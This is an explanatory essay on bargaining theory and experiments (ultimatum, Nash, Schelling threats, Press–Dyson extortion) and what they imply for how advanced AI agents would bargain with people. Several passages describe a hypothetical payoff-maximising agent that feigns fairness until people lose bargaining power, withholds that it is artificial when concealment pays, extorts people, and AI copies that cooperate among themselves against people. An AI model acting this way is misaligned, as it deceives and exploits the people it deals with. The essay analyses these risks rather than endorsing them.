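# How advanced AI agents would bargain with people, and how they would handle threats

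## Bargaining games and how people play them

Two or more parties bargain when they could all gain from an agreement but want different shares of the gain. For example, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, or a union and an employer over wages. Bargaining has been a subject of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, since the mid-twentieth century. Since the early 1980s, experimental economists have also watched people play simplified bargaining games for real money. The same tools are now used to study how an AI system far more capable than any person would bargain with people.

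Expectations differ widely about how an advanced AI agent would bargain with a person. It might press for everything the person would concede. It might split things evenly, as people often do, or turn down bad offers and threats on principle. It might stop bargaining altogether because it could take what it wanted, unless law and enforceable promises gave it more to gain from dealing honestly. Each expectation depends on claims about how bargaining works, most of which trace back to a few simple games.

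### One offer, one answer

The ultimatum game reduces bargaining to one offer and one answer. One player, the proposer, has a sum of money, say 100, and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they get that part and the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. In the standard experiment, the players stay anonymous.

Suppose that both players are payoff maximisers, meaning they care only about their own expected payoff, and that each knows this about the other. One can then solve the game by backward induction, which starts from the last move. The responder accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it yields 0. The proposer can work this out beforehand, so the proposer offers 1 and keeps 99. Threatening to reject anything below 40 would not help the responder, because the proposer knows that a payoff maximiser would still accept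 1 once it was offered.

People do not play like this. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7% of the sum on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The average offer was 40.4%, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations* (Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2021), included only experiments with real money, anonymous players and a plain version of the rules. It estimated the average offer at 42.6%.

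People most often offer half, according to the summary of the human evidence in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026). The language models tested in that paper ranged from offering very little to giving most of the money away. *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (Chhabra, Deshmukh and Srinivasa, 2024) puts the chance of rejection at around 50% for offers of 20% or less. At that rate, a proposer who offers 20 out of 100 keeps 80 half the time and gets nothing otherwise, for an average of 40. An offer of 40 does better if more than two in three responders accept it.

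Economists use the dictator game, in which the second player must accept whatever the first one gives, to test whether a 40% offer is generous or merely prudent. The Cochard meta-analysis also covered 144 dictator results and estimated an average gift of 30.6%, which suggests that proposers add about 12 points because the other side can refuse. The gap varies greatly by country. In the least developed countries in the sample, the fitted averages were 42.5% when the responder could refuse and 36.5% when they could not, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the most developed countries, they were 38.3% and 20.6%, so roughly half of the usual offer there seems to depend on the responder's power to refuse.

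### Culture, stakes and competition

Single studies suggest large cultural differences. Joseph Henrich found an average offer of 26% among 21 Machiguenga participants in the Peruvian Amazon, while the figure in an experiment in Japan was 51%. But when Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped their results by region, offers did not differ significantly. Rejection rates did, with responders in Asia rejecting more often than those in the United States, and Americans in the east more often than those in the west. It is hard to tell how much of this is cultural, because most studies sample one city per country, and two of them reached opposite results on whether Americans or Japanese offer more. Still, no society that researchers have tested fits the textbook prediction of near-zero offers.

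The effect of stakes matters more for the question of powerful AI agents, because laboratory sums are small and the bargains people worry about are large. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies of the two games, with 3,233 participants, and found that stake size had almost no effect on what proposers offered in the ultimatum game. The standardised difference was 0.02, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

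Responders reject low offers less often when more money is at stake. This is hard to observe because proposers rarely make insulting offers when the sums are large. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) used a design that drew out many low offers, in villages in north-east India, with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410). Responders rejected the same percentage offer less often as the sum grew, and rejections nearly disappeared at the highest stakes. Fairness can still matter when the sums are large. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of the field, cites experiments with up to $10,000 in which people still gave up money out of regard for others. But a responder who turns down a fifth of $10 loses only $2, far less than a fifth of a year's income. Rejection rates from ordinary laboratory games therefore probably overstate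 how often people would refuse a lopsided offer that was worth a lot to them.

Competition changes outcomes even faster. Fehr and Charness report that when one proposer faces several responders, any of whom can accept, offers become much more unequal, rejections drop sharply and the proposer keeps most of the money. With several proposers and one responder, nearly everything goes to the responder. The people in these experiments are no greedier than those in the two-player game, but a responder who refuses on principle achieves nothing if another accepts. An agent that could open talks with thousands of people at once would often be in the single proposer's position.

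### Why people turn down money

The standard account of rejections comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes and dislike them more when they are the ones behind. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, give the two-player version. If player i gets x and player j gets y, player i's satisfaction is

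U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

Here a is the weight on being behind and b is the weight on being ahead. At most one penalty applies at a time.

The lowest share that a responder will accept follows in a few lines. Let the total be 1 and the offer be s, less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth s − a(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives both players nothing, which is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts when

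s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, or s(1 + 2a) ≥ a, or s ≥ a/(1 + 2a)

A responder with a = 0 maximises their own payoff and accepts any offer. With a = 1, the cut-off is one third. The cut-off stays below one half however large a becomes, so this model predicts that no one rejects an even split.

Fehr and Schmidt also suggested how the weights might be distributed, choosing values that fit earlier ultimatum experiments. The table also shows how much a proposer would earn on average, out of 100, by offering exactly each group's cut-off.

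| Weight on being behind (a) | Share of people | Lowest share accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | just above 0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% | 45 |
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 60 |
| 4 | 10% | 44% | 56 |

A proposer who cared only about money and knew this distribution would offer a third, which is far from an even split but also far from 1 out of 100. A fairly generous offer is therefore weak evidence that the proposer is fair-minded, whether the proposer is a person or a machine. Explaining the spike in offers at one half requires the other weight, b. Anyone with b above 0.5 would rather give a unit away than keep it and be two units further ahead, and so splits evenly even when the other player cannot refuse. Fehr and Schmidt put 40% of people in that group.

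Nunnari and Pozzi gathered 145 estimates of a from the literature and found an average of 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642. In the formula, that average gives a cut-off of about 24%, and the interval gives a range of 19% to 28%. This is consistent with the finding that offers of a fifth or less fail about half the time. But the estimates vary widely. About 40% are zero or negative, and estimates from strategic games are higher than those from tasks where a person chooses between two divisions with no opponent. So a seems to reflect more than a fixed taste for equality.

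The formula is also wrong about stakes, because its cut-off stays at the same percentage even when every sum is a thousand times larger. The Indian villagers became much more willing to accept a low share as the sums grew. The formula therefore works reasonably well for small sums between strangers, but poorly for offers that could change someone's life.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, list spite, reciprocity, anger and frustration among the rival explanations that researchers have proposed for why people reject offers. Their model combines a dislike of being behind, which in this setting is equivalent to spite, with a moral motive that gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the model, spite is both necessary and sufficient for rejecting a positive offer, though morality raises the lowest offer that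 mildly spiteful people will accept. When they fitted the model to experimental data, they found that the people who reject low offers include some who would give nothing as dictators and some who would give a substantial share. An agent could not tell from a refusal alone which kind of person it was dealing with.

### What each side has without a deal

In the ultimatum game, both players leave with nothing if they fail to agree. Outside the laboratory, people usually have something to fall back on, such as another buyer or the job they already hold. The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no agreement. The surplus is the total gain to both parties from agreeing.

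In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) the mathematician John Nash asked how two rational players should divide a surplus when neither can dictate the terms. Nash wrote down four conditions for a reasonable answer. The players should leave nothing on the table. Players in identical positions should get identical results. The answer should not depend on the units in which one measures a player's satisfaction. And if someone removes options that the players would not have chosen anyway, the choice should stay the same. Exactly one rule meets all four, and it is now called the Nash bargaining solution: choose the division that makes the product of the two players' gains as large as possible. If the players receive x and y, and would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, they should maximise

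(x − d₁)(y − d₂)

If two players are splitting 100, and the first can get 40 elsewhere while the second can get nothing, the surplus is 60. An even split of the 100 gives gains of 10 and 50, with a product of 500. A split of 80 and 20 gives gains of 40 and 20, with a product of 800. The product is highest, at 900, when the split is 70 and 30 and each side gains 30. When both players value money in proportion to its amount, the rule always gives each player their fallback plus half the surplus.

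That calculation illustrates much of what people call bargaining power. If the second player finds an alternative worth 20, the split moves to 60 and 40. If the first player's alternative improves from 40 to 80, it moves to 90 and 10. The first player could also gain by making the other side's fallback worse. If the first player can, at no cost, make the second player lose 20 when they fail to agree, the surplus grows to 80 and the first player gets 80 of the 100, although nobody has produced anything. Attitudes to risk also matter. If the second player's satisfaction rises only with the square root of the money, as it might for someone who badly needs the first few units, the original split of 70 and 30 becomes 80 and 20.

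A proposer's outside option also weakens the responder's fairness objection to a low offer. A responder with a = 1 rejects anything under 33 out of 100 when rejection leaves both with nothing. If the proposer would still get 40 after a rejection, rejecting leaves the responder 40 behind instead of equal, so the lowest acceptable offer falls to 20.

Nash's rule specifies a division but not how the players reach it. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modeled a process in which they alternate offers. One player proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or waits a round and makes a counter-offer, with no limit on the number of rounds. Money later is worth less to both players than money now, so each offers just enough to make the other prefer accepting to waiting. If they know each other's circumstances, they settle at once, and the more patient player gets more. If they are equally patient, the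 outcome approaches Nash's as the waits become very short.

The example with 70 and 30 assumes that the first player collects the 40 for as long as the two fail to agree. If the first player can get the 40 only by ending the negotiation for good, then two equally patient players in Rubinstein's model still split 50–50, because threatening to leave for 40 is a bluff when staying is worth 50.

### Threats and commitment

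*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, is about bluffs of that kind. Its best-known idea is that a bargainer can gain by having fewer options. A negotiator who is under orders to concede nothing, and has no authority to change those orders, may get a better deal than one who is free to compromise, if the other side knows about the orders.

The game of chicken shows why. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other driver's.

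| | Other driver swerves | Other driver drives on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **You drive on** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

Your best choice is to drive on and collect 5 if you expect the other driver to swerve, and to swerve and lose 1 instead of 100 if you expect them to drive on. Either driver's victory is therefore a stable outcome, and which one occurs depends on what the drivers expect of each other, not on the payoffs alone. Even a small chance that the other driver will go straight can be enough to make you swerve. If that probability is p, you lose p on average by swerving, while driving on gives you an average of 5(1 − p) − 100p. Swerving is better when p exceeds 5/104, a little under 5%, and this threshold would be lower if the crash were worse.

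In a game of chicken, a driver can commit to going straight by tearing out the steering wheel and throwing it from the window. A commitment is a choice made in advance that the chooser cannot later undo, or would lose by undoing. Once the wheel is gone, the other driver must choose between swerving, for a payoff of −1, and crashing, for −100. This works only if the other driver sees the wheel thrown out in time to swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, both get −100, so a contest to commit first can end worse than ordinary haggling.

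Merely announcing "I will drive on whatever you do" is much less effective. If the other driver keeps going anyway, the one who made the announcement still has to choose between −1 for swerving and −100 for crashing, and has every reason to swerve. Any threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out has this problem. Once the threat has failed to change what the other side does, the threatener gains nothing by carrying it out, and a target who can reason this far has no cause to give in. Schelling observed that a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails, whereas a promise is a burden when it works. A threat is credible if the other side has reason to believe it would be carried out.

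Other things besides destroying the wheel can supply the reason. A landlord with hundreds of tenants may evict one at a loss because the others are watching. A firm can post a bond that it forfeits if it backs down. Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. Nobody would believe a threat to start a ruinous war over a small dispute, but a country can credibly take steps that raise the risk of one. In the chicken game described above, a 5% risk is enough.

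An angry or envious responder can make a credible threat without these devices. If someone with a = 1 is offered 20 out of 100, accepting is worth 20 − 60, or −40, to them, and refusing is worth 0. They would rather refuse, so the threat that seemed empty under backward induction is credible. Proposers seem to believe it, since they offer more in ultimatum games than in dictator games. Responders may be less resolute when they face an actual offer, though. Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher in experiments where responders had to name a binding cut-off before seeing any offer than in those where they answered an actual one. The researchers take this as a sign that deciding in advance makes people think harder about fairness, but it could equally be that refusing is easier before any money has been offered.

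## The view that advanced AIs will take as much as people will let them

This view assumes an AI agent that maximises its own payoff or that of whoever it works for, and that can predict fairly accurately which offers people will turn down. The agent need not share people's dislike of unfair offers, but it has good reason to know about it. It plans around fairness norms and makes whatever offer leaves it with the most on average.

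Such an agent would rarely offer 1 out of 100, as the textbook proposer does, because it knows that most people would refuse.

### Predicting what people will refuse

Good evidence supports the claim about prediction, some of it more than twenty years old. In *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004) built an agent for a game in which two players need coloured tiles to cross a board. One player proposes a swap, and the other accepts or rejects it. If they fail to agree, each player keeps their original tiles. This is an ultimatum game with a more complicated surplus.

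The researchers first recorded 192 games between people. From these they learned a model with several types of responder. Each type puts its own weights on four things: the responder's gain from the swap, the two players' joint gain, how far ahead the responder would finish, and how much more the responder would gain than the proposer. The model turns the weighted sum into a probability of acceptance, P. The agent then picks the swap with the highest value of

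P × (its score if the swap goes through) + (1 − P) × (its score without a swap)

averaged over the types of responder. Fairness appears in the agent's model of people and nowhere in its own goal. It outscored the human proposers, and it also outscored two programs that followed game theory, one playing the equilibrium offer and the other the Nash bargaining solution. Only ten people took part in that final test, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the agent had never met any of them before.

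Later agents needed less preparation. *Efficient agents for Cliff-Edge environments with a large set of decision options* (Katz and Kraus) describes one that starts with no data, meets a new person in every game and learns the population's habits as it plays. In *Gender-Sensitive Automated Negotiators* (Katz and Kraus, 2007), an agent that used separate models for men and women earned more in almost all of the four kinds of interaction tested. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) reports that behaviour generated by a language model can stand in for human behaviour in models of how people interact, including in the ultimatum game, so an agent may not need to practise on people.

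### What the best offer depends on

Suppose an agent has learned how often people accept each offer from a total of 100. The numbers below are invented, but they fit the finding that people reject offers of a fifth or less about half the time.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.20 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 56 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 57 |
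| 50 | 1.00 | 50 |

The agent earns the most by offering 40, which gets it 57% of the sum on average. People offer about the same in experiments, so someone who saw only the offers would take the agent for an ordinary, fairly decent person.

Suppose that people come to accept 20 with probability 0.8, and nothing else changes. Offering 20 now earns 80 × 0.8, or 64, so the agent's best offer falls from 40 to 20. The agent would make this switch if more than about 71% of people would accept 20, because 57/80 is 0.7125. With the probability at 0.8, it would still switch if people also became more willing to accept 30, as long as fewer than about 91% would accept it.

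After the change, the average amount responders receive falls from 38 to 16. They used to receive 40 in 95% of games and now receive 20 in 80%. They also reject one offer in five instead of one in twenty, even though they have become more willing to accept low offers.

Several things could shift the curve in this way. Andersen and colleagues found that rejections nearly disappeared at the highest stakes in the Indian villages they studied, so an agent that offered 40 in a laboratory might offer far less in a bargain over a year's income. Competition between responders has a similar effect. People might also get used to low offers, or the agent might persuade them that a low offer was reasonable. A norm-exploiting agent can therefore look fair for years, until people become less willing to reject low offers. Changing how often responders accept low offers, and checking whether the agent's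 offers change in response, would give better evidence than its record of fair offers, because an agent that valued an even split for its own sake would keep offering one.

### Agents that know each person's limit

The agent in the example knows how people behave on average but not the least each person would accept. According to the table, that minimum is 10 for 20% of people, 20 for 30%, 30 for another 30%, 40 for 15% and 50 for 5%. If the agent knew each person's minimum and offered exactly that, it would never be rejected. It would earn 74.5 on average instead of 57, and the responders would get 25.5 instead of 38.

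This loss is very uneven. If the agent offers everyone 40, someone who would settle for 10 gets 40, and someone who insists on 50 gets nothing. If it tailors its offers, the first person gets 10 and the second gets 50. A person who refuses a uniform offer loses money, and any benefit goes to whoever meets the agent later, but people who hold out against an agent that tailors its offers collect the benefit themselves.

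Over time, that could make people more demanding. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models 100 human proposers, who offer either 10% or 50% of a sum, and 100 human responders, who either accept anything or insist on 50%. People tend to copy whoever in their own group earns more. Without AI agents, low offers usually take over, because responders who refuse them lose money and proposers cannot see in advance who will refuse. The paper then adds AI proposers that know each responder's limit and offer the least that the responder will accept. A payoff maximiser with the same knowledge would do the same, since keeping 50% of the sum is better than being rejected and keeping 90% is better still.

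These agents made the human population fairer. When people almost always copied the higher earner, about 8 of the informed agents were enough to make 50% offers the norm among people. It took 58 AI responders that always reject low offers to do the same. But fairness became the near-permanent outcome in only about half of the settings that Song and colleagues tried. The figure of 8 also needs some care, because a handful of informed agents could plausibly protect a fair norm but would find it much harder to create one. By the model's payoff formulas, if all the human proposers already offer 50%, a single informed agent makes holding out worthwhile. If they all offer 10%, holding out is worthwhile only when there are more than 25 such agents.

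An earlier model had less tidy results. In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023), offers and limits can take any value up to half, and about a tenth of people's interactions are with artificial agents. The agents infer each person's limit and offer exactly that. When people make offers to them, they are more likely to accept the higher ones. The population can end up in any of three states:

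- People become fair to everyone.
- People make and accept offers close to zero, as they would have done without the agents.
- People demand as much as they can and offer each other less than that, so they reject one another's offers and reach deals only with the machines.

Cimpeanu and Stewart also asked whether an agent should reveal that it is artificial. In their model, the agent earns most from a given person either by always revealing it or by never revealing it. Which policy earns more depends on how the person's behaviour changes when they know, and on how accurately the agent can read them when they know and when they don't. An agent that cared only about its payoff would therefore be honest about this with some people and not others.

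The agents in both models reward people for holding out, and so teach them to hold out for more. Their designers intended this, because the agents are there to spread fairness. Neither model considers that a capable payoff maximiser would notice this effect. If it expected to strike thousands more bargains, it might prefer to offer everyone 20 and accept the extra rejections for a while, so that people learned that holding out gains them nothing. Work on repeated games shows how far one player can push another in this way.

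### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the same two players play repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's past moves. For decades, the best-known lesson from this repeated game was that simple, fair reciprocity does well.

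The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson complicated that lesson. Their 2012 paper, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed, unequal division of the gains, whatever the other player does. A player using such an extortion strategy chooses an extortion factor, say 3, and its average gain above 1, the payoff from mutual defection, will then be three times the opponent's. To enforce this, it only has to remember the previous round and cooperate with the probabilities in the last column.

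| Previous round | Extorter's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Extorter's gain above 1, minus 3 × opponent's | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 | 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is 1/26 of the number in the fourth column, plus 1 if the extorter has just cooperated. After mutual cooperation, for example, the entry is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13.

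*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a short proof that the rule works. The extorter's rate of cooperation has to stay between 0 and 1, so it cannot keep rising or falling, and over a long game the adjustments to it must average out to zero. Each adjustment is a fixed fraction of the number in the fourth column, so that number must average zero too. The extorter's gain is therefore three times the opponent's, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

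The opponent can still choose how large both gains are. If it always defects, the game settles into mutual defection and both players get 1. If it always cooperates, let x be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates. Then

x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), which gives x = 7/11

The opponent earns 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The opponent would earn 3 a round if both players always cooperated, but its best reply to this extorter is to cooperate every time, even though the extorter defects in 4 rounds out of 11.

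Each increase in the extortion factor gains the extorter less than the one before. With a factor of 5, a fully cooperative opponent earns 1.59 and the extorter 3.94. The extorter's score stays below 13/3, or about 4.33, however high the factor. The opponent's best score, meanwhile, falls towards the 1 it could get by always defecting, so even a completely selfish extorter has to leave its opponent some reason to cooperate.

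Press and Dyson also proved that if a player reacts only to the last round, the opponent gains nothing from a longer memory, because some strategy that also looks only at the last round would score just as well. Adapting did not help the opponent either. They simulated an opponent that kept making small changes to its strategy whenever these raised its own score. In every run, it ended up cooperating fully and the extorter, using a factor of 5, collected the maximum score, though they did not prove that this always happens.

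### When the opponent understands

An opponent who realises that the extorter could choose a different strategy faces an ultimatum game. With a factor of 3, the opponent is offered a quarter of whatever the two gain over mutual defection. It can accept by cooperating or refuse by defecting, which leaves both players without those gains. A responder with the average dislike of being behind that Nunnari and Pozzi found would accept a share of about 24% or more, so a person might well either accept or refuse 25%. A later section covers experiments that matched people with extortion strategies.

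An opponent who refuses is hoping that the extorter will notice and lower the factor, which can work only if the extorter is watching. Press and Dyson imagine an extorter who sets the strategy running and leaves, and refusing that player is futile. Extortion therefore depends on commitment, as Schelling's threats do, and a program that nobody can change during the game is a convincing way to commit. But if the opponent has also set a program running, one that answers defection with defection, nobody is there to give way on either side. Malik (2020), in *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that an extorter facing tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, eventually settles into permanent mutual defection.

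Extorters do just as badly against each other. If each insists on three times the other's gain, both gains must be zero. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion does not last in a large population whose members copy whatever earns most, because extorters meet more often as it spreads. AI agents might avoid this problem. *The Art of War*, a paper on strategies in evolving populations, notes that strategies in this family can do well if players can identify their opponents and treat different types differently. Copies of one AI model might recognise each other, cooperate among themselves, and extort only people.

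Even without such recognition, extortion can last when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, or people and AI agents. Hilbe and colleagues found that the side that adapts more slowly then has the advantage. The faster side keeps adjusting to the terms it is offered, and the slower side eventually settles on terms that exploit this. In one of their simulations, the slower side took more than 90% of the surplus.

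It is not obvious whether AI agents or people would set the terms. An AI agent that runs unchanged for months does not adapt, so a customer who needs a deal today has to adapt to it. But if its developer keeps retraining it on the results of its negotiations, the agent may adapt much faster than human ideas of fairness do, and people could then set the terms. In *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013), the victims of extortion are pure payoff maximisers, who choose whatever gives them the highest payoff against the strategy they face. A payoff-maximising AI agent would be open to extortion in the same way unless it sometimes refused a profitable deal to get better terms later. Roemheld adds that in some games the victim can extort the extorter. This is possible when a player can guarantee itself more than it would get if both sides carried out their threats, as a driver in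 the game of chicken can by swerving.

These results do not give a strategy for winning every repeated game. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well across all kinds of tournament. Extortion works on opponents who adapt and do not fight back, so an agent would first have to work out whether it was facing such an opponent.

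### Whether trained systems maximise payoffs

The main objection to this view is that an advanced AI system need not be a payoff maximiser, because what it pursues depends on its training. If developers reward it only for the money it wins, it may well bargain like one. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* trained a proposer and a responder by reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever has earned it reward. The proposer learned to make unfair offers, and the responder learned to accept any split.

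Language models, by contrast, learn first from human writing, which is full of fairness norms, and then from further training that often rewards helpful and considerate answers. The language models in Araujo and Uhlig's study differed widely in how much they offered, which would be surprising if capable systems naturally became payoff maximisers. Developers can also choose which preferences to train in, and *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) proposes doing this by fine-tuning on examples.

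This objection is strong against the claim that capability alone makes an agent greedy, but weaker as a forecast of how AI agents will bargain, because the people who use them also influence how they behave. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gave language models one-sentence instructions before a series of money-division games. Models told to care only about their own payoff generally maximised it, while those told to care only about fairness generally chose the most equal division. A company that deploys a negotiating agent will probably tell it to get the best price. Even if the model would not otherwise pursue money, the person bargaining with it will then face something close to a payoff maximiser.

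Delegation may also remove some of the restraint that people show face to face. *How Automated Agents Treat Humans and Other Automated Agents* (Katz and Kraus, 2008) found that people who bargained directly treated human opponents differently from machines, but the agents they designed to bargain for them gave humans no special consideration. Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that delegating to AI can increase dishonest behaviour, which is not the same as hard bargaining, though both are easier to delegate than to do oneself.

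Competition could then make agents more ruthless, even if nobody wants a ruthless agent. If buyers compare negotiating agents by how much money they bring in, agents that accept worse deals than they could get will lose customers, and developers will copy the agents that earn more or retrain their own to be like them. But this would select for hard bargaining only if hard bargaining earns more, and the failure of extortion in large populations is one reason to doubt that it always does. Much depends on whether buyers judge an agent by the price it gets in each deal or by its results over years, including the customers it lost. A large competition between AI negotiators, discussed in a later section, offers some direct evidence on which styles win.

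## The view that AIs will keep the fairness norms they learn from people

Language models learn mostly from human writing, which is full of people who split bills evenly, resent greedy landlords and praise fair dealing. Later training tends to reward considerate answers. If an AI agent's goals depend on its training, then on this view an agent built on such a model will bring human fairness norms to its bargaining. It will also keep them as it becomes more capable, because being good at planning gives it no reason to care less about fairness.

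People may even teach AIs to be fairer than they are themselves. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) ran two online experiments, with 213 and 335 participants, in which people accepted or rejected offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. In the first, the researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than a control group did. Self-interest could explain this, so in the second experiment the researchers told another group that the AI would bargain only with other people. That group rejected low offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves.

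Participants lost little money by refusing an offer, because they received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24. Turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues also left participants to guess how the AI would learn from them. The experiments show one way that extra fairness could get into training data, but it is less clear what a model would learn from it. If people refuse $3 more often when they think a machine is learning from them, a system trained on their answers will overestimate how often people refuse $3. It might then make better offers only to avoid being refused.

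### Holding a norm, imitating it and predicting it

An agent that offers 40 out of 100 in the ultimatum game may hold a fairness norm, meaning that it would share the money even if nobody could punish it for keeping everything. It may instead be imitating people. The game is one of the most written-about experiments in economics, and a model that has read hundreds of descriptions of it could give the usual answer without tending to be fair in other settings, such as a contract dispute. Or, like the payoff maximiser in the previous section, the agent may offer 40 because it predicts that the responder will refuse anything less.

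All three agents behave alike in an ordinary ultimatum game, but their differences matter a great deal for a powerful AI system. The predicting agent stops being fair once people can no longer refuse its offers, and the imitating agent may stop once the situation no longer resembles the experiment. Only an agent that holds the norm would keep sharing with people who had lost their bargaining power.

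The dictator game helps to distinguish an agent that holds a fairness norm from one that shares only to avoid rejection. The recipient cannot refuse, so the second kind of agent should give nothing, while the first should still give something. It may give less than it would offer in the ultimatum game, where it could also be worried about rejection. Imitation is harder to rule out, because the dictator game is famous too. Researchers can test for it by changing the wording of the game to see whether the behaviour persists, or by examining the model's internal workings.

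### How much language models offer

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to propose splits of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model bargained for itself in some prompts and advised a user in others, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share the responder should accept.

| Model | Average offer | Change for each tenfold rise in the sum | Change when the responder is a person | Lowest share accepted |
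| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | no clear change | +7 points | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +6 points | −24 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | −5 points | +27 points | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9 points | no clear change | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5 points | +7 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13 points | +13 points | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini comes close to the textbook payoff maximiser in both roles, so learning from human text does not guarantee human norms. The two most generous models offered well over half, which people rarely do. Llama 3.3 70B looks the most human on average, but only because the average mixes very different answers. With $10 at stake, it offered an AI responder about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person, and neither split fits any human fairness norm.

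Four of the six models offered more to people than to AIs. This could reflect consideration for people or a prediction that people refuse low offers more often than machines do. The models' stated reasons mostly suggest prediction. According to Araujo and Uhlig, the models treated rejection as the main danger and usually brought up fairness as a way to get an offer accepted. In one answer, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and give away $9 to be sure of getting something. But these explanations are weak evidence of what produced the offers, because some contained mistakes, such as calling the game zero-sum or appealing to tit for tat in a game with a single round.

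Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers gave up. They assumed that a person would accept 25% or more, and that an AI would accept its own stated minimum or more. With a minimum of 25 out of 100, the proposer could keep 75. A proposer who offers 40 keeps 60, giving up 15 of the possible 75, or 20%. A proposer who offers less than 25 gives up all 75, because the responder refuses.

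Every model gave up a large share of the possible payoff in at least some conditions, and usually more when the responder was a person. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training for politeness has over-corrected the models. That fits Llama 3.3 70B, which gave up 96% when it played for itself against another AI, because it handed over nearly all the money. It does not fit GPT-5 mini, which gave up 8% when it played for itself against an AI and 60% against a person. Its offers to people there averaged about 18% of the money, so most of the loss must have come from offers that were too low. Gemma, advising one person on an offer to another, gave up 100% because it offered almost nothing. Since the models lost money by offering too little as well as too much, the size of the loss is a poor measure of how fair they are.

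### When the recipient cannot refuse

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games. The researchers took the instructions from the experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in Indian villages. These instructions explain that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer earns the most by making the lowest one. The villagers who heard this offered 19% on average. The researchers adapted the instructions for the dictator game and asked each model 150 times in every condition. The table shows averages across sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees.

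| Model | Gift as dictator | Offer in ultimatum game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
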